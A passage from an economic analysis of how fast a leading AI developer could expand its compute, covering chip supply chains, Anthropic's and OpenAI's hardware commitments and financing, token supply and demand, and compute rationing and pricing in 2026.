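A developer with 1% of the world's compute probably couldn't start that fast, because it would have fewer chips for both experiments and AI researchers. If its first doubling took six months, it would need about 15 months even with an r of 3. A developer the size of OpenAI would need a time close to the leads that American companies have had, which are at most about two months. With an r of 1, that developer would have to keep its new methods secret for about a month longer than that.

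## How fast a leader can add hardware

A developer that can't get far enough ahead on software within a few months will need more chips. It can order new ones or take over chips already running elsewhere. New chips usually take a year or more to arrive. Anthropic's recent growth relied on capacity it had bought 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware. Ordering so early involves a lot of guesswork. The Indian Express quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describing his company's future compute needs as a "cone of uncertainty" so wide that mistakes are hard to avoid.

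### From a design to a running chip

A new chip goes through seven stages before it does any useful work:

| Stage | Main suppliers | Time | Tightest limit reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google with Broadcom, Amazon, AMD | Usually years | Buyers reserve new chips before they ship |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Many months for a stock of chips; 2–3 years for a new factory | The most advanced factories are full |
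| Packaging | Mainly TSMC | Part of the same many months | One of the two main limits in 2025 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Buyers contract a year or more ahead | Demand likely to exceed supply until at least 2029 |
| Data-centre construction | Hyperscalers and developers such as TeraWulf | About 6 to 30 months at one Kentucky site | Electricians and local opposition |
| Power | Utilities, or generators on site | Depends on the site | Grid connections |
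| Installation | Cloud companies | Weeks to three months | Buildings that have power |

A leader can skip the design stage by ordering an existing chip, but the chip still has to be fabricated in a factory called a fab, which prints circuits on silicon. Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* reported in spring 2026 that TSMC's most advanced fabs were running at full capacity. TSMC planned to spend about $55 billion on expansion that year, 34% more than in 2025, but much of that spending won't increase chip output until the new fabs open.

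Packaging joins the processor to high-bandwidth memory, stacks of very fast memory that sit beside it. A March 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that packaging and this memory, not the processors, limited AI chip production in 2025. Memory is still scarce. By November, Micron had contracted more than 75% of its deliveries for the 2027 financial year, according to Fakti.bg. Coherent, which makes optical parts for moving data between chips, had filled nearly all its capacity for 2027, and some customers were reserving parts for 2028.

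Even ordinary processors are running short. AI agents use them to coordinate their work, and Morgan Stanley estimates that agents need one ordinary processor for every AI chip, compared with one for every twelve AI chips for chatbots.

A leader also needs buildings to house the chips. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, TeraWulf reported a lease in July for about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, which it will deliver across 2027 and 2028. At another of its sites, in New York State, the company had to compete with a new football stadium for electricians. By one count, local opposition and lawsuits blocked or delayed $156 billion worth of American data-centre projects in 2025.

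Electricity may be the hardest input to add quickly. Anthropic used to look for larger sites, but it began considering sites of 200 megawatts and then of only 50, with batteries and natural gas to supplement the grid. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports that in June the American energy regulator ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users. New rules might shorten the wait for a connection, but any new power lines would still have to be built.

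Some of these stages can overlap. If a building takes 18 months and the chips take 12, the developer can order the chips six months after construction starts and have both ready at the same time. Ordering the chips earlier wouldn't speed up the project. The slowest stage therefore determines how long the project takes, and it isn't always the same one. In the spring, an analyst at SemiAnalysis said there weren't enough chips for the data centres under construction. In September, Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, complained of a huge shortage of power and labour. Both may have been right, since a company can run short of chips at one site and electricity at another.

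The suppliers have also been more cautious than their customers, because they worry about owning idle factories if demand falls. Since 2024, the five largest American hyperscalers have tripled their capital spending to more than $750 billion a year. About 50 large makers of chips, chipmaking tools, servers and cooling equipment have raised theirs by only half, and together they will spend less than a third as much as the hyperscalers.

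### How fast the world adds compute

Epoch AI estimates that the world's computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1 (*Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months*, 2026). It also estimates that the capacity of newly sold chips has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which seems inconsistent with the first rate.

The two rates differ mainly because they cover different years. Epoch AI says quarterly additions grew roughly 6-fold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived just after the first ChatGPT. One year of 6-fold growth followed by two of 2.5-fold growth multiplies sales by 37.5, an average of about 3.3-fold a year.

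A stock of compute can also grow at a faster rate than annual sales. Suppose the world has 2 units of compute at the end of 2022, including 1 added that year, and annual additions then grow at those rates.

| Year | Added | Stock at year-end | Growth in additions | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 2 | | |
| 2023 | 6 | 8 | 6-fold | 4-fold |
| 2024 | 15 | 23 | 2.5-fold | 2.9-fold |
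| 2025 | 37.5 | 60.5 | 2.5-fold | 2.6-fold |
| 2026 | 93.8 | 154.3 | 2.5-fold | 2.5-fold |

After the 2023 surge, each year's additions are large compared with the small stock from earlier years, so the stock grows faster than the additions until the two rates converge. Emberson explains in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that the 3.3-fold trend comes from quarterly sales, so the difference in the years covered probably matters more than the difference between sales and stock.

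2.5-fold growth is the better guide for forecasting the next year or two. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and buyers may have been waiting for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. A single supplier's shipments can grow much faster than the total. Epoch AI estimated in a November *Data Insights* entry that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled in one quarter, to 2 million H100e. That is more computing power than OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025.

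### What Anthropic has ordered

The prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 shows how a leading developer tries to get more than its share of this growth. The updated version discloses $895.4 billion in commitments through 2045, most of which Anthropic can't cancel. *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (CNA) reports at least $518 billion with six partners in an earlier draft, and Tom's Hardware added up $782 billion to $807 billion from the first public version. New contracts explain part of the increase, and the rest comes from differences in what was counted.

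Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* gives a slightly newer total of about $900.9 billion, of which only $70.7 billion was due within 12 months of the end of September. The amount due in those 12 months is still nearly four times Anthropic's yearly rate of spending on compute in the first half of 2026, and slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's pace of $17 billion a quarter.

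The delivery dates matter more than the total for a leader trying to pull ahead quickly.

| Supplier | Hardware | Value | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Nvidia chips | Up to $120.5 billion | In full by December 2026 |
| Amazon | Amazon's Trainium and other chips | At least $110 billion | Nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026, up to 5 in all |
| Broadcom | Google TPUs on five-year leases | About $161.2 billion | Some in 2026, more from 2027 |
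| AMD | AMD chips | Over $20 billion expected | From 2027 |
| Google and other TPU providers | Google TPUs | $125–150 billion (estimated) | 2028 to 2031 |

SpaceX can deliver quickly because it already owns data centres full of chips. Anthropic signed its agreements with SpaceX between May and October 2026, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. But either company can end them on 90 days' notice after the initial periods, so Anthropic could lose this hardware almost as fast as it got it.

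Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly see Anthropic as a competitor and wouldn't provide all the capacity it wanted, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*. Anthropic therefore turned to smaller cloud companies and former cryptocurrency miners, who already had land and grid connections. It has also started designing data centres and buying chips and cooling equipment itself.

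People with knowledge of its plans told reporters that Anthropic would have more than 3.5 gigawatts in 2026 and aimed to double that in 2027. OpenAI had estimated its capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so its power would grow about 2.5-fold in 2026 and 2-fold in 2027. Its computing power would grow faster, because new chips do more with each watt. If the chips it adds in 2027 do three times as much per watt as its existing ones, doubling its power would quadruple its compute:

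3.5 GW × 1 + 3.5 GW × 3 = 14, compared with 3.5 before

If the chips do only one and a half times as much computing per watt, the leader's compute would grow 2.5-fold, about as fast as the world's, and its share wouldn't change. Any delay in the new buildings would reduce its share.

### Whether money is the limit

Anthropic announced a $50 billion programme in November 2025, when its revenue was below $9 billion a year, so its existing profits couldn't have paid for it. Lenders provided nearly $50 billion, much of it before revenue rose sharply in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026).

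About $34.5 billion of this was for more than a gigawatt of TPU systems. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the hardware and leases it for five years to Anthropic, whose payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the hardware sold. Broadcom then covers any remaining losses on $30 billion of the loans, up to $29 billion.

The other $4.5 billion has no guarantee from Broadcom. Its lenders get 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest guaranteed part. The rate is higher both because there is no guarantee and because the guaranteed lenders get repaid first. Investors were still willing to take some of the risk of lending to Anthropic without a guarantee.

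Another $15.2 billion was for five data centres with room for 1.43 gigawatts of equipment. Google covers part of the loss if Fluidstack, which rents these buildings for Anthropic, stops paying. Broadcom and Google both benefit when Anthropic uses more TPUs, so they have a reason to back it with their good credit.

The debt totals at most about $45 billion per gigawatt, including roughly $11 billion for the building. Project Rainier's campus in Indiana cost less per gigawatt, at about $35 billion for 1.1 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI. At these prices, the 3.5 gigawatts that Anthropic hopes to add in 2027 would cost between $110 billion and $160 billion.

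Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier developers' compute, and later events support this. In October, banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance another $63 billion of Broadcom equipment for Anthropic. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), Anthropic's share sale and a private placement raised $107 billion in November, even though the Nasdaq had fallen more than 11% since early October. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and credit lines at the end of September.

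This makes the feedback from income to hardware stronger than in Sytsma's model, because Anthropic's lenders paid for hardware based on income they expected the company to earn years later, not income it already had.

Borrowing against future income also makes a leader more fragile. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* describes an agreement that lets Anthropic pay some of its rent to Broadcom with up to $42 billion in notes, which are debt that can convert into shares. The interest rate is normally 9% but rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, so borrowing would cost more just when Anthropic was short of money. A finance professor quoted in the article warns that suppliers' guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system.

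Some of the companies that build and run data centres are already under financial strain. CoreWeave paid $846 million in interest in one quarter, and shares in IREN, a smaller cloud company, fell 42% within a month. A leader with plenty of cash could still get its hardware late if the company building its data centre can't borrow.

### The ceiling on investment

If a leader with 12% of the world's compute quadruples its own in a year while the world's total grows 2.5-fold, its share rises to about 19%, and the productivity advantage it needs to match everyone else combined falls from 7.3 times to about 4.2 times. But once the leading developers hold most of the world's compute, they can't quadruple theirs unless the world's total grows almost as fast.

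Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would then require investment to more than double every year, even though chips keep getting cheaper for their speed. To keep the stock quadrupling, additions have to quadruple too:

yearly growth in investment = 4 / yearly improvement in compute per dollar

Historically, a dollar has bought about 30% more AI compute each year, so investment would have to grow about 3.1-fold a year. The improvement seems to have been larger in 2025, when new compute grew 2.7-fold while the hyperscalers' capital spending grew 70%, so each dollar bought about 1.6 times as much as the year before. At that rate, investment would have to grow 2.5-fold a year. The table starts from Epoch AI's figure of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

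| Year | If investment doubles | If it grows 2.5-fold | If it grows 3.1-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 2028 | $2 trillion | $2.5 trillion | $3.1 trillion |
| 2029 | $4 trillion | $6.3 trillion | $9.5 trillion |
| 2030 | $8 trillion | $15.6 trillion | $29 trillion |

A trillion dollars is almost 1% of what the world produces in a year. The figure in the middle column would therefore reach about a seventh of today's world output by 2030, and the figure in the last column would exceed a quarter. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be possible only if AI had already begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

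The world's compute would keep growing even if investment stayed flat. Suppose the stock is 100 units, 60 of them added this year, and each dollar buys 1.6 times as much compute each year. The world would add 96 units next year, nearly doubling its stock, and another 154 the year after, for growth of about 1.8-fold. A leader can get a lot more compute in those years, but it can't raise its share much if it already holds most of the total.

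In November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that several chipmakers were planning production on the assumption that OpenAI, Anthropic and a few others would buy huge volumes from each of them. Nvidia, for example, says OpenAI has committed to building 12 gigawatts of computing infrastructure by 2030, and AMD also names OpenAI as a customer for its newest systems. If a developer has room for 10 gigawatts and three suppliers each expect to sell it 6, they will build capacity for 18 gigawatts but sell the developer at most 10.

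Altman agreed that supply was still behind demand in the short term, and he had earlier urged TSMC to "just build more capacity". His warning about a surplus deserves some attention because a buyer normally gains when suppliers build too much. A surplus would let a leader with cash expand cheaply for a while. But it would also confirm the suppliers' fears about idle factories, and if they cut investment, the next shortage would be worse. The fear of a surplus may also hold back investment now.

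### Could AGI speed up the supply chain?

A leader with AGI might be able to avoid these delays. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two feedback loops through hardware and one through software. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips, which run more and better AI. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories and everything those factories need.

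| Feedback loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make new chips | About 65% | About a million-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build new fabs | About 80% | About 100,000-fold with energy available on Earth |

Forethought calls the numbers very rough, and the probabilities leave out obstacles such as regulation and war. The case for the chip-technology loop is based on history, in which each doubling of hardware research effort has led to about five doublings of computing power per dollar. Part of that effort was physical experiments and equipment, which thinking can't replace, so an AI that did only the thinking would achieve less. Only about a hundredfold improvement seems possible with current kinds of chip.

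Better chip designs could still help without new fabs, because each wafer would produce more computing power. Suppose a leader has 12% of the world's compute and gets 15% of the new chips in a year when the world's stock grows 2.5-fold. It ends the year with about 14%. If it alone had a design that did twice as much with the same silicon, it would end with about 21%. That gain is useful, but the first improved chips would arrive many months after the leader finished the design, and the leader would still depend on TSMC to make them. If an AGI worked for Nvidia, its designs would improve the chips of the leader's rivals too.

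The delay is a serious problem for a leader that is only two months ahead. By the time its new chips were running, its rivals would probably have AI that could design similar ones. So the chip-technology loop is more likely to extend a large lead gained through software than to create a large lead. A leader whose software was improving very quickly might also gain more from its existing chips during those months than from the new ones.

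The production loop is slower to start but can grow further before reaching its limits. If robots can build more robots and all the equipment for making chips, twice as many robots can build twice as much. Growing production 100,000-fold takes about 17 doublings, which would take 17 years at one a year, or a little over four years at one every three months. Forethought expects improving AI to shorten the delays, for example by finding faster ways to build fabs, but progress in robotics has been slower than in most areas of AI.

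Physical production also gives power to people other than the AI's owner. Forethought expects a software intelligence explosion to concentrate power among those who own AI chips and algorithms, most likely in the United States. If progress also depended on chip technology, companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would share that power. If it depended on building factories, China and the Gulf states might have an advantage, because they have strong industries and fewer restrictions on construction. A leader with the best AI but few factories would have to make deals with these companies and countries, which could then bargain for its AI.

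## How demand from deployed systems affects access to compute

Until new chips arrive, a leader that wants more compute has to outbid others for existing chips. It competes with the owners of every AI system in use, whether the system writes software, answers customers or chooses advertisements, because much of the same hardware can run all of them. As these systems become more useful, their owners can pay more for chips, and the price of compute rises towards the value of the work it can do.

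Higher chip prices could restrain a leader by limiting how many more chips it can afford. They could also help the leader if its system earns more per chip than any other, because it could then outbid its rivals.

### How the bidding works

Suppose a market has only 10 chips, and four kinds of user want them:

| Use | Chips wanted | Most the user would pay per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| The leader's coding agent | 4 | $8 |
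| A rival's chatbot | 4 | $5 |
| Research experiments | 4 | $3 |
| Choosing advertisements | 4 | $2 |

The coding agent and the chatbot get all the chips they need, research gets the remaining two, and the price settles at $3 per chip per hour. Another company then launches an AI accountant that needs four chips and can pay $6 for each. The coding agent and the accountant now take eight chips, the chatbot gets two, and research and advertising get none. The price rises to $5. The leader still has its four chips, but it now keeps only $3 of the $8 that each one earns per hour, down from $5.

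The higher price matters even for chips the leader already has. If the leader uses one for research or for planning its strategy, it gives up the $5 an hour somebody else would pay for the chip. Before the accountant arrived, the same hour of research cost $3.

Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of how much revenue a leading developer gives up by not using all its compute to serve customers. In the first half of 2026, it had $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, according to figures from Tom's Hardware. That is nearly $7 of revenue for each dollar spent. It spent at least $5.9 billion more on training, research and its own use of Claude. At the same rate, that compute would have earned another $40 billion. The revenue it actually gave up was much smaller, because extra customers would have paid less and Anthropic would have had no new models to sell them.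 Still, the gap between revenue and the cost of serving customers suggests that compute cost far less than it was worth in its best uses. One reason is that Anthropic had bought much of its capacity 12 to 18 months earlier.

### Reading, writing and the world's supply of tokens

The price of compute should keep rising if demand grows faster than supply. Epoch AI's May 2026 study of the world's capacity to run AI models compared estimates of the number of tokens the world's chips could produce and the number of tokens people would want.

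A model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it reads the whole input at once and stores the results in memory. In the second, called decoding, it writes its answer one token at a time, and for every token the chips fetch the model's parameters and the stored results from memory again. The speed of prefill therefore depends mainly on how fast the chips calculate, while the speed of decoding depends mainly on how fast they move data.

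Providers can save time by overlapping the stages, so that chips waiting for data from memory start reading the next requests. Epoch AI modelled a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running the open-weight model Kimi K2.6. If each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the time to serve B users together is, in theory:

time in milliseconds = the larger of 1.5 × B and 869 + 0.5 × B

The first expression gives the time for arithmetic and the second the time for moving data. Fetching the parameters 1,000 times takes up nearly all of the 869 milliseconds, and it takes as long for one user as for hundreds.

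| Users served together | Time | Output tokens per second from the rack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 919 ms | 109,000 |
| 869 | 1,304 ms | 667,000 |
| 2,000 | 3,000 ms | 667,000 |

Adding users increases the rack's output until it serves about 870. Beyond that, its processors are fully busy, and more users only make everyone wait longer. With 25,000 tokens of input, the limit is about 130 users.

Real chips are slower than this. Epoch AI adjusted the model to fit 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same design as K2.6. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their rated speed for arithmetic and 30% for moving data, and each token took an extra 5 milliseconds. These corrections reduced the estimate for a GB200 rack from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. The tests used much smaller systems than a full rack, so the rack estimate is partly an extrapolation.

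Chip makers had sold roughly 48,000 racks of the GB200 and its successor by the end of 2025. For those racks combined, the corrected model gives Epoch AI's range of 500 million to 20 billion output tokens a second.

### How long spare capacity would last

Demand is harder to estimate, because nobody counts all the tokens people use or knows how many more they would use if they could. Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, but most were probably input. Epoch AI guesses that about 130 million were output. Another estimate is that all providers together process about 5 billion tokens a second, which would include around 560 million output tokens if the proportions were the same.

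Epoch AI also estimated how many tokens software engineers might want to use. About 14 million of the world's 30 million engineers use AI every day. Meta's employees each used roughly 1 million output tokens a day, and some Apple engineers may spend up to $300 a day, which would buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6.

14 million × 1 million tokens a day ≈ 160 million tokens a second

14 million × 25 million tokens a day ≈ 4 billion tokens a second

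Epoch AI rounds this to a range of 200 million to 4 billion. The top of the range is hard to believe as a forecast of demand at current prices. If 14 million engineers each spent $300 every working day, together they would spend about $1 trillion a year.

The growth rates matter more than the starting point. Both Google's tokens and the total for all providers had grown about 10-fold in a year, while Epoch AI expected capacity to grow 3.4-fold. If capacity is S times demand today, it lasts for:

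t = ln(S) / ln(10 / 3.4)

The highest supply estimate, which assumes 8,000 tokens of input, is five times the highest demand estimate, and demand would catch up with it in about 1.5 years. With the 25,000 tokens of input typical of coding agents, supply is only 1.5 times the highest demand estimate, and with 128,000 it is already less than that demand.

Epoch AI's November figure for growth in the capacity to run agents is 4.6-fold in a year. It isn't quite the same measure, but it suggests that supply may be growing faster than this. The table compares the two rates.

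| Capacity compared with demand | If capacity grows 3.4-fold a year | If it grows 4.6-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 5 months | 6 months |
| 5 times | 18 months | 25 months |
| 100 times | 4.3 years | 5.9 years |

Faster growth in capacity delays the shortage by some months, but slower growth in demand could delay it much longer. If demand grew 5-fold a year and capacity 4.6-fold, demand would take 19 years to use up the fivefold margin.

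Tenfold growth in tokens also doesn't require tenfold growth in compute, because many of the new tokens may come from smaller, cheaper models. Epoch AI expects that in a compute shortage, ordinary users would move to small models, which improve quickly, while customers with valuable work would pay more for the largest ones. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that usage has been rising faster than costs have been falling, so total spending keeps going up.

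### Rationing in 2026

The shortage was visible before Epoch AI published its study. In late March, Anthropic began limiting how many tokens its subscribers could use between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays. Scientific American reported that some heavy users took 20 minutes to use up an allowance meant to last five hours. Anthropic also stopped some outside tools from drawing on its flat-rate subscriptions.

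Anthropic's service for software developers was also unreliable. Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out* reports that it was available 98.95% of the time over 90 days, which amounts to about 23 hours of failures. The 99.99% that customers usually expect would allow 13 minutes. The head of the software company Retool thought Anthropic's model was the best for businesses but, because of the outages, switched to a model from OpenAI, which had more chips.

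OpenAI was short of chips as well. It closed Sora, its video-generation app, partly to free compute for coding and business products. Its finance chief said she spent a lot of time looking for last-minute capacity. On 20 April, GitHub, Microsoft's coding site, stopped accepting new subscriptions to its programming assistant, according to Hindustan Times. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* reports that the coding company Windsurf introduced new quotas and that OpenAI began charging businesses for coding agents by the token instead of by the message.

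The researcher Lennart Heim told Scientific American that AI companies preferred usage limits to higher prices so that everybody could still try the product, though he expected them to raise prices eventually. Limits also keep a company from losing customers it may want later, when it has more chips. In a textbook market, companies would instead raise prices until demand fell to what they could supply.

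The companies that rent out chips were less hesitant to raise prices. The hourly price of an Nvidia Blackwell chip rose from $2.75 to $4.08 in two months that spring. The cloud company CoreWeave raised its prices by more than 20% and asked smaller customers to commit for three years instead of one. By October, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, a one-year contract for an H100 cost 60% more than a year earlier. The H100 came out in 2022, and old chips normally get cheaper as better ones arrive. The increase is good evidence for the bidding argument, because the chip hadn't improved and only demand for it had risen.

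### When the owner won't sell

The owner of the chips may turn down even a high bid if it comes from a competitor. Amazon, Google and Microsoft wouldn't rent Anthropic all the capacity it wanted. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also asked Meta, which declined for the time being.

Elon Musk's SpaceX rented its chips to Anthropic, although Musk had criticised the company publicly and was building a competing model. The chips were probably worth more to Anthropic than to SpaceX, whose own AI products earned much less. A rival in that position can make more money by renting out its chips than by using them to compete. Google and Amazon have less reason to rent out theirs, because they can use them for profitable businesses of their own.

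### Signs of a surplus

By the end of the year, some developers had more capacity than they needed. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported in December that AI startups were quietly trying to rent out servers, according to brokers who arrange such deals. According to a summary in the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal, one of these startups was earning tens of millions of dollars a month from its main business, and prices for multi-year leases had fallen sharply.

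Waters (2026) writes in *The Pump Before the Dump* that SpaceX cut its rental price for Blackwell chips by as much as 35% in November, only five weeks after Musk had told investors that every hyperscaler was pursuing the company for more compute. Waters takes the cut as a sign that the AI boom is weakening. It could also mean that SpaceX had just opened a lot of new capacity and wanted to fill it quickly.

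Other reports from the same weeks describe a continuing shortage. Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze* says rental prices had risen 20% to 70% over the year. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* says some companies that rent chips and resell the capacity had started buying hardware because they couldn't find enough to rent. But World Journal also cites three price indexes that had stayed fairly stable, although most of their data came from smaller cloud companies, not the hyperscalers.

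A shortage and a surplus can exist together because companies have to commit to chips long before they know how many they will need. During the shortage, some companies signed contracts for more than they needed as a precaution. When their customers didn't arrive, they were left with idle chips that another company might have wanted a year earlier or in a different place. TechRadar's *'5% utilization is a math fail'* reports an extreme example from the software company Cast AI, which found that businesses used on average only 5% of the capacity of the AI chips in their cloud systems. Cast AI sells tools for reducing this kind of waste, so it has an interest in finding a lot of it, and its data are weak evidence about frontier developers.

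Slower demand is the more serious possibility. World Journal mentions two measures of AI spending that had stopped growing, partly because customers' token use hadn't risen enough to offset lower prices. Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter to $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. At that rate, revenue would grow 4.6-fold in a year, but it had more than doubled in the second quarter. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* suggests that demand for Anthropic's products may be nearly saturated. A chip shortage would also have slowed sales, so the revenue figures alone can't establish whether demand weakened.

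### Customers against research

The same competition for chips takes place inside each developer. OpenAI's roughly even split between research and serving users in 2025 was a change from 2024, when more had gone to research, according to Epoch AI. Its accounts are consistent with a shift towards users. Jacobs, in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, reports these figures:

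| OpenAI's spending | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion | 2.5-fold |
| Cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | $7.50 billion | 2.8-fold |

These figures include costs other than compute, such as salaries in research spending. The cost of revenue probably leaves out some of the cost of serving free users, who are the great majority of users. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* says the full cost of running OpenAI's models quadrupled in 2025, partly because demand was higher than expected and the company had to buy expensive capacity at short notice.

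A developer's total share of the world's compute can grow while the share it uses for research shrinks. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used half of its compute for research, and that half was about 5.4% of the 16 million H100e then operating worldwide. Suppose OpenAI's compute quadruples in a year while the world's triples, and serving customers takes 70% of OpenAI's compute instead of half. OpenAI's share of the world's compute would rise from 11% to 14.5%, but the share used for research would fall to 4.4%. OpenAI would have 2.4 times as many chips for research, though the rest of the world may have added more.

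Anthropic went the other way.

| Anthropic's compute spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training, research and internal use | At least 51% | At least 66% |
| Serving paying customers | At most 44% | At most 27% |
| Free users | At most 5% | At most 7% |

Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use rose to about five times the previous year's level, while its spending on serving customers rose to only 2.3 times, even though it was turning away some of their requests. This may be partly because it had learned to serve each customer more cheaply. But it could have moved more chips from research to customers and mostly chose not to, so higher demand doesn't automatically move chips out of research. A developer that believes its next model will be worth far more than today's sales has a reason to ration customers' access instead, as long as investors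 will cover any losses.

OpenAI seems to plan something similar. In early 2026, it forecast that it would spend $665 billion on training and running models through 2030, with nearly $440 billion of that, or about two-thirds, going to training.

### Does the crowd restrain the leader?

A crowd of deployed systems makes compute more expensive for a leader, but money may not be what stops it. Suppose a leader wanted another 4 million H100e for three months, roughly a tenth of what the world would have at the end of 2026 if its stock grew 2.6-fold that year. At $6 an hour, about three times the usual price for an H100e, this would cost:

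4 million × $6 × 2,190 hours ≈ $53 billion

Anthropic had nearly three times that much available at the end of September, but it would have much more trouble finding the chips. Most of them are under contract for years, and to supply them, their owners would have to break agreements with other customers or interrupt their own businesses. Existing contracts therefore do more than high prices to protect the rest of the world from a sudden bid.

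The leader could get chips more quickly by cutting off its own customers. At the end of 2025, this would have doubled OpenAI's research compute, but the company would have given up almost $2 billion a month in revenue. In early 2026, it would have increased Anthropic's research compute by at most about half, because customers were using so little. A company that believed it was a month or two away from a decisive lead could accept the lost revenue. Over a year, it would lose customers for good and might have trouble paying its lenders, so the need to serve customers limits a leader's compute much more in a long contest than in a short one.

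Much of the demand for AI also helps the leading developer get compute, and demand restrains that developer only when it is for other companies' systems. People who use Claude need chips to run it, but they get them through Anthropic, and their payments help Anthropic rent more. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026 and took in $17 billion from customers. If most of the world's demand for AI were for one developer's models, growth in that demand would increase that developer's share of compute.

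### Does scarcity favour the leader?

The argument that scarcity helps the leader starts from the fact that the leader's system is more productive. Suppose rivals can earn $5 from each chip-hour and the leader's system does twice as much useful work with the same chip. If customers pay the same for each unit of work, the leader earns $10 per chip-hour. It can outbid every rival by offering a little over $5 and still keep nearly $5.

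The leader can't keep outbidding other buyers for compute across the whole market, because the more work it sells, the less customers will pay for each additional unit. If the price of its work fell by half, its chips would earn $5 an hour and it would have no reason to outbid anyone for more. How far it can expand depends on how much more AI work people want at lower prices, and spending figures from late 2026 suggest they may want less than developers expected.

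Scarcity has hurt small developers. Cloud companies now often ask for up to 30% of a multi-year contract in advance, and sometimes for a guarantor. One startup needed just 120 chips for two months and couldn't find a suitable contract. Such newcomers are also the most likely to try unusual methods, so a leader that fears being overtaken by a new approach benefits when they can't get chips.

Among large companies, the advantage is less clear. Google and Meta own their chips and can pay for them with advertising revenue, so higher rental prices don't force them to sell. The company with the best product may also have ordered too little compute. Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, argues that Anthropic was likely to suffer for underestimating demand, after Amodei had criticised competitors for taking too much risk. OpenAI had more chips that spring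 because it had committed more money earlier, when it was less obvious that it would need them.

Anthropic caught up partly by paying more for short-term compute. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, blames these purchases for the company's swing from a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter to a loss in the third, when they made up about half of its compute spending. OpenAI had a similar experience in 2025, when its gross margin fell from 40% to 33%, short of its 46% target. When a leader has to buy quickly, chip owners collect a good part of what its better model earns, as they did when the AI accountant entered the market with 10 chips.

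If chips become plentiful, the leader can buy more of them cheaply, but so can the startups that high prices had shut out. A leader that signed long-term contracts during the shortage would also still be paying more for those chips than newcomers paid for theirs. Understanding AI estimates that Anthropic's annual revenue has to grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to cover what it has ordered. In a surplus, Anthropic could stop renting chips from SpaceX or ask for a lower rent, but it would still owe Amazon, Google and Broadcom for theirs.

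## Who decides what the compute is used for

SpaceX owns the chips that Anthropic rents in Memphis. Anthropic runs its models on them, much of the time for tasks that its customers choose, and the American government can restrict who uses them. The owner, the developer, the customer and the state all have some power over the same chips, but an analyst who calculates compute shares has to credit them to just one.

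An owner can refuse to rent out its chips, or can take them back when a contract ends. A developer that rents them decides which models run on them and can move them from serving customers to research. A customer sets the task, within the limits the developer has built into the model. A state can forbid a sale or a use even if it owns no chips. The developer usually has the most direct control from day to day, but it can lose that if the owner or the state steps in.

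### Colossus 1

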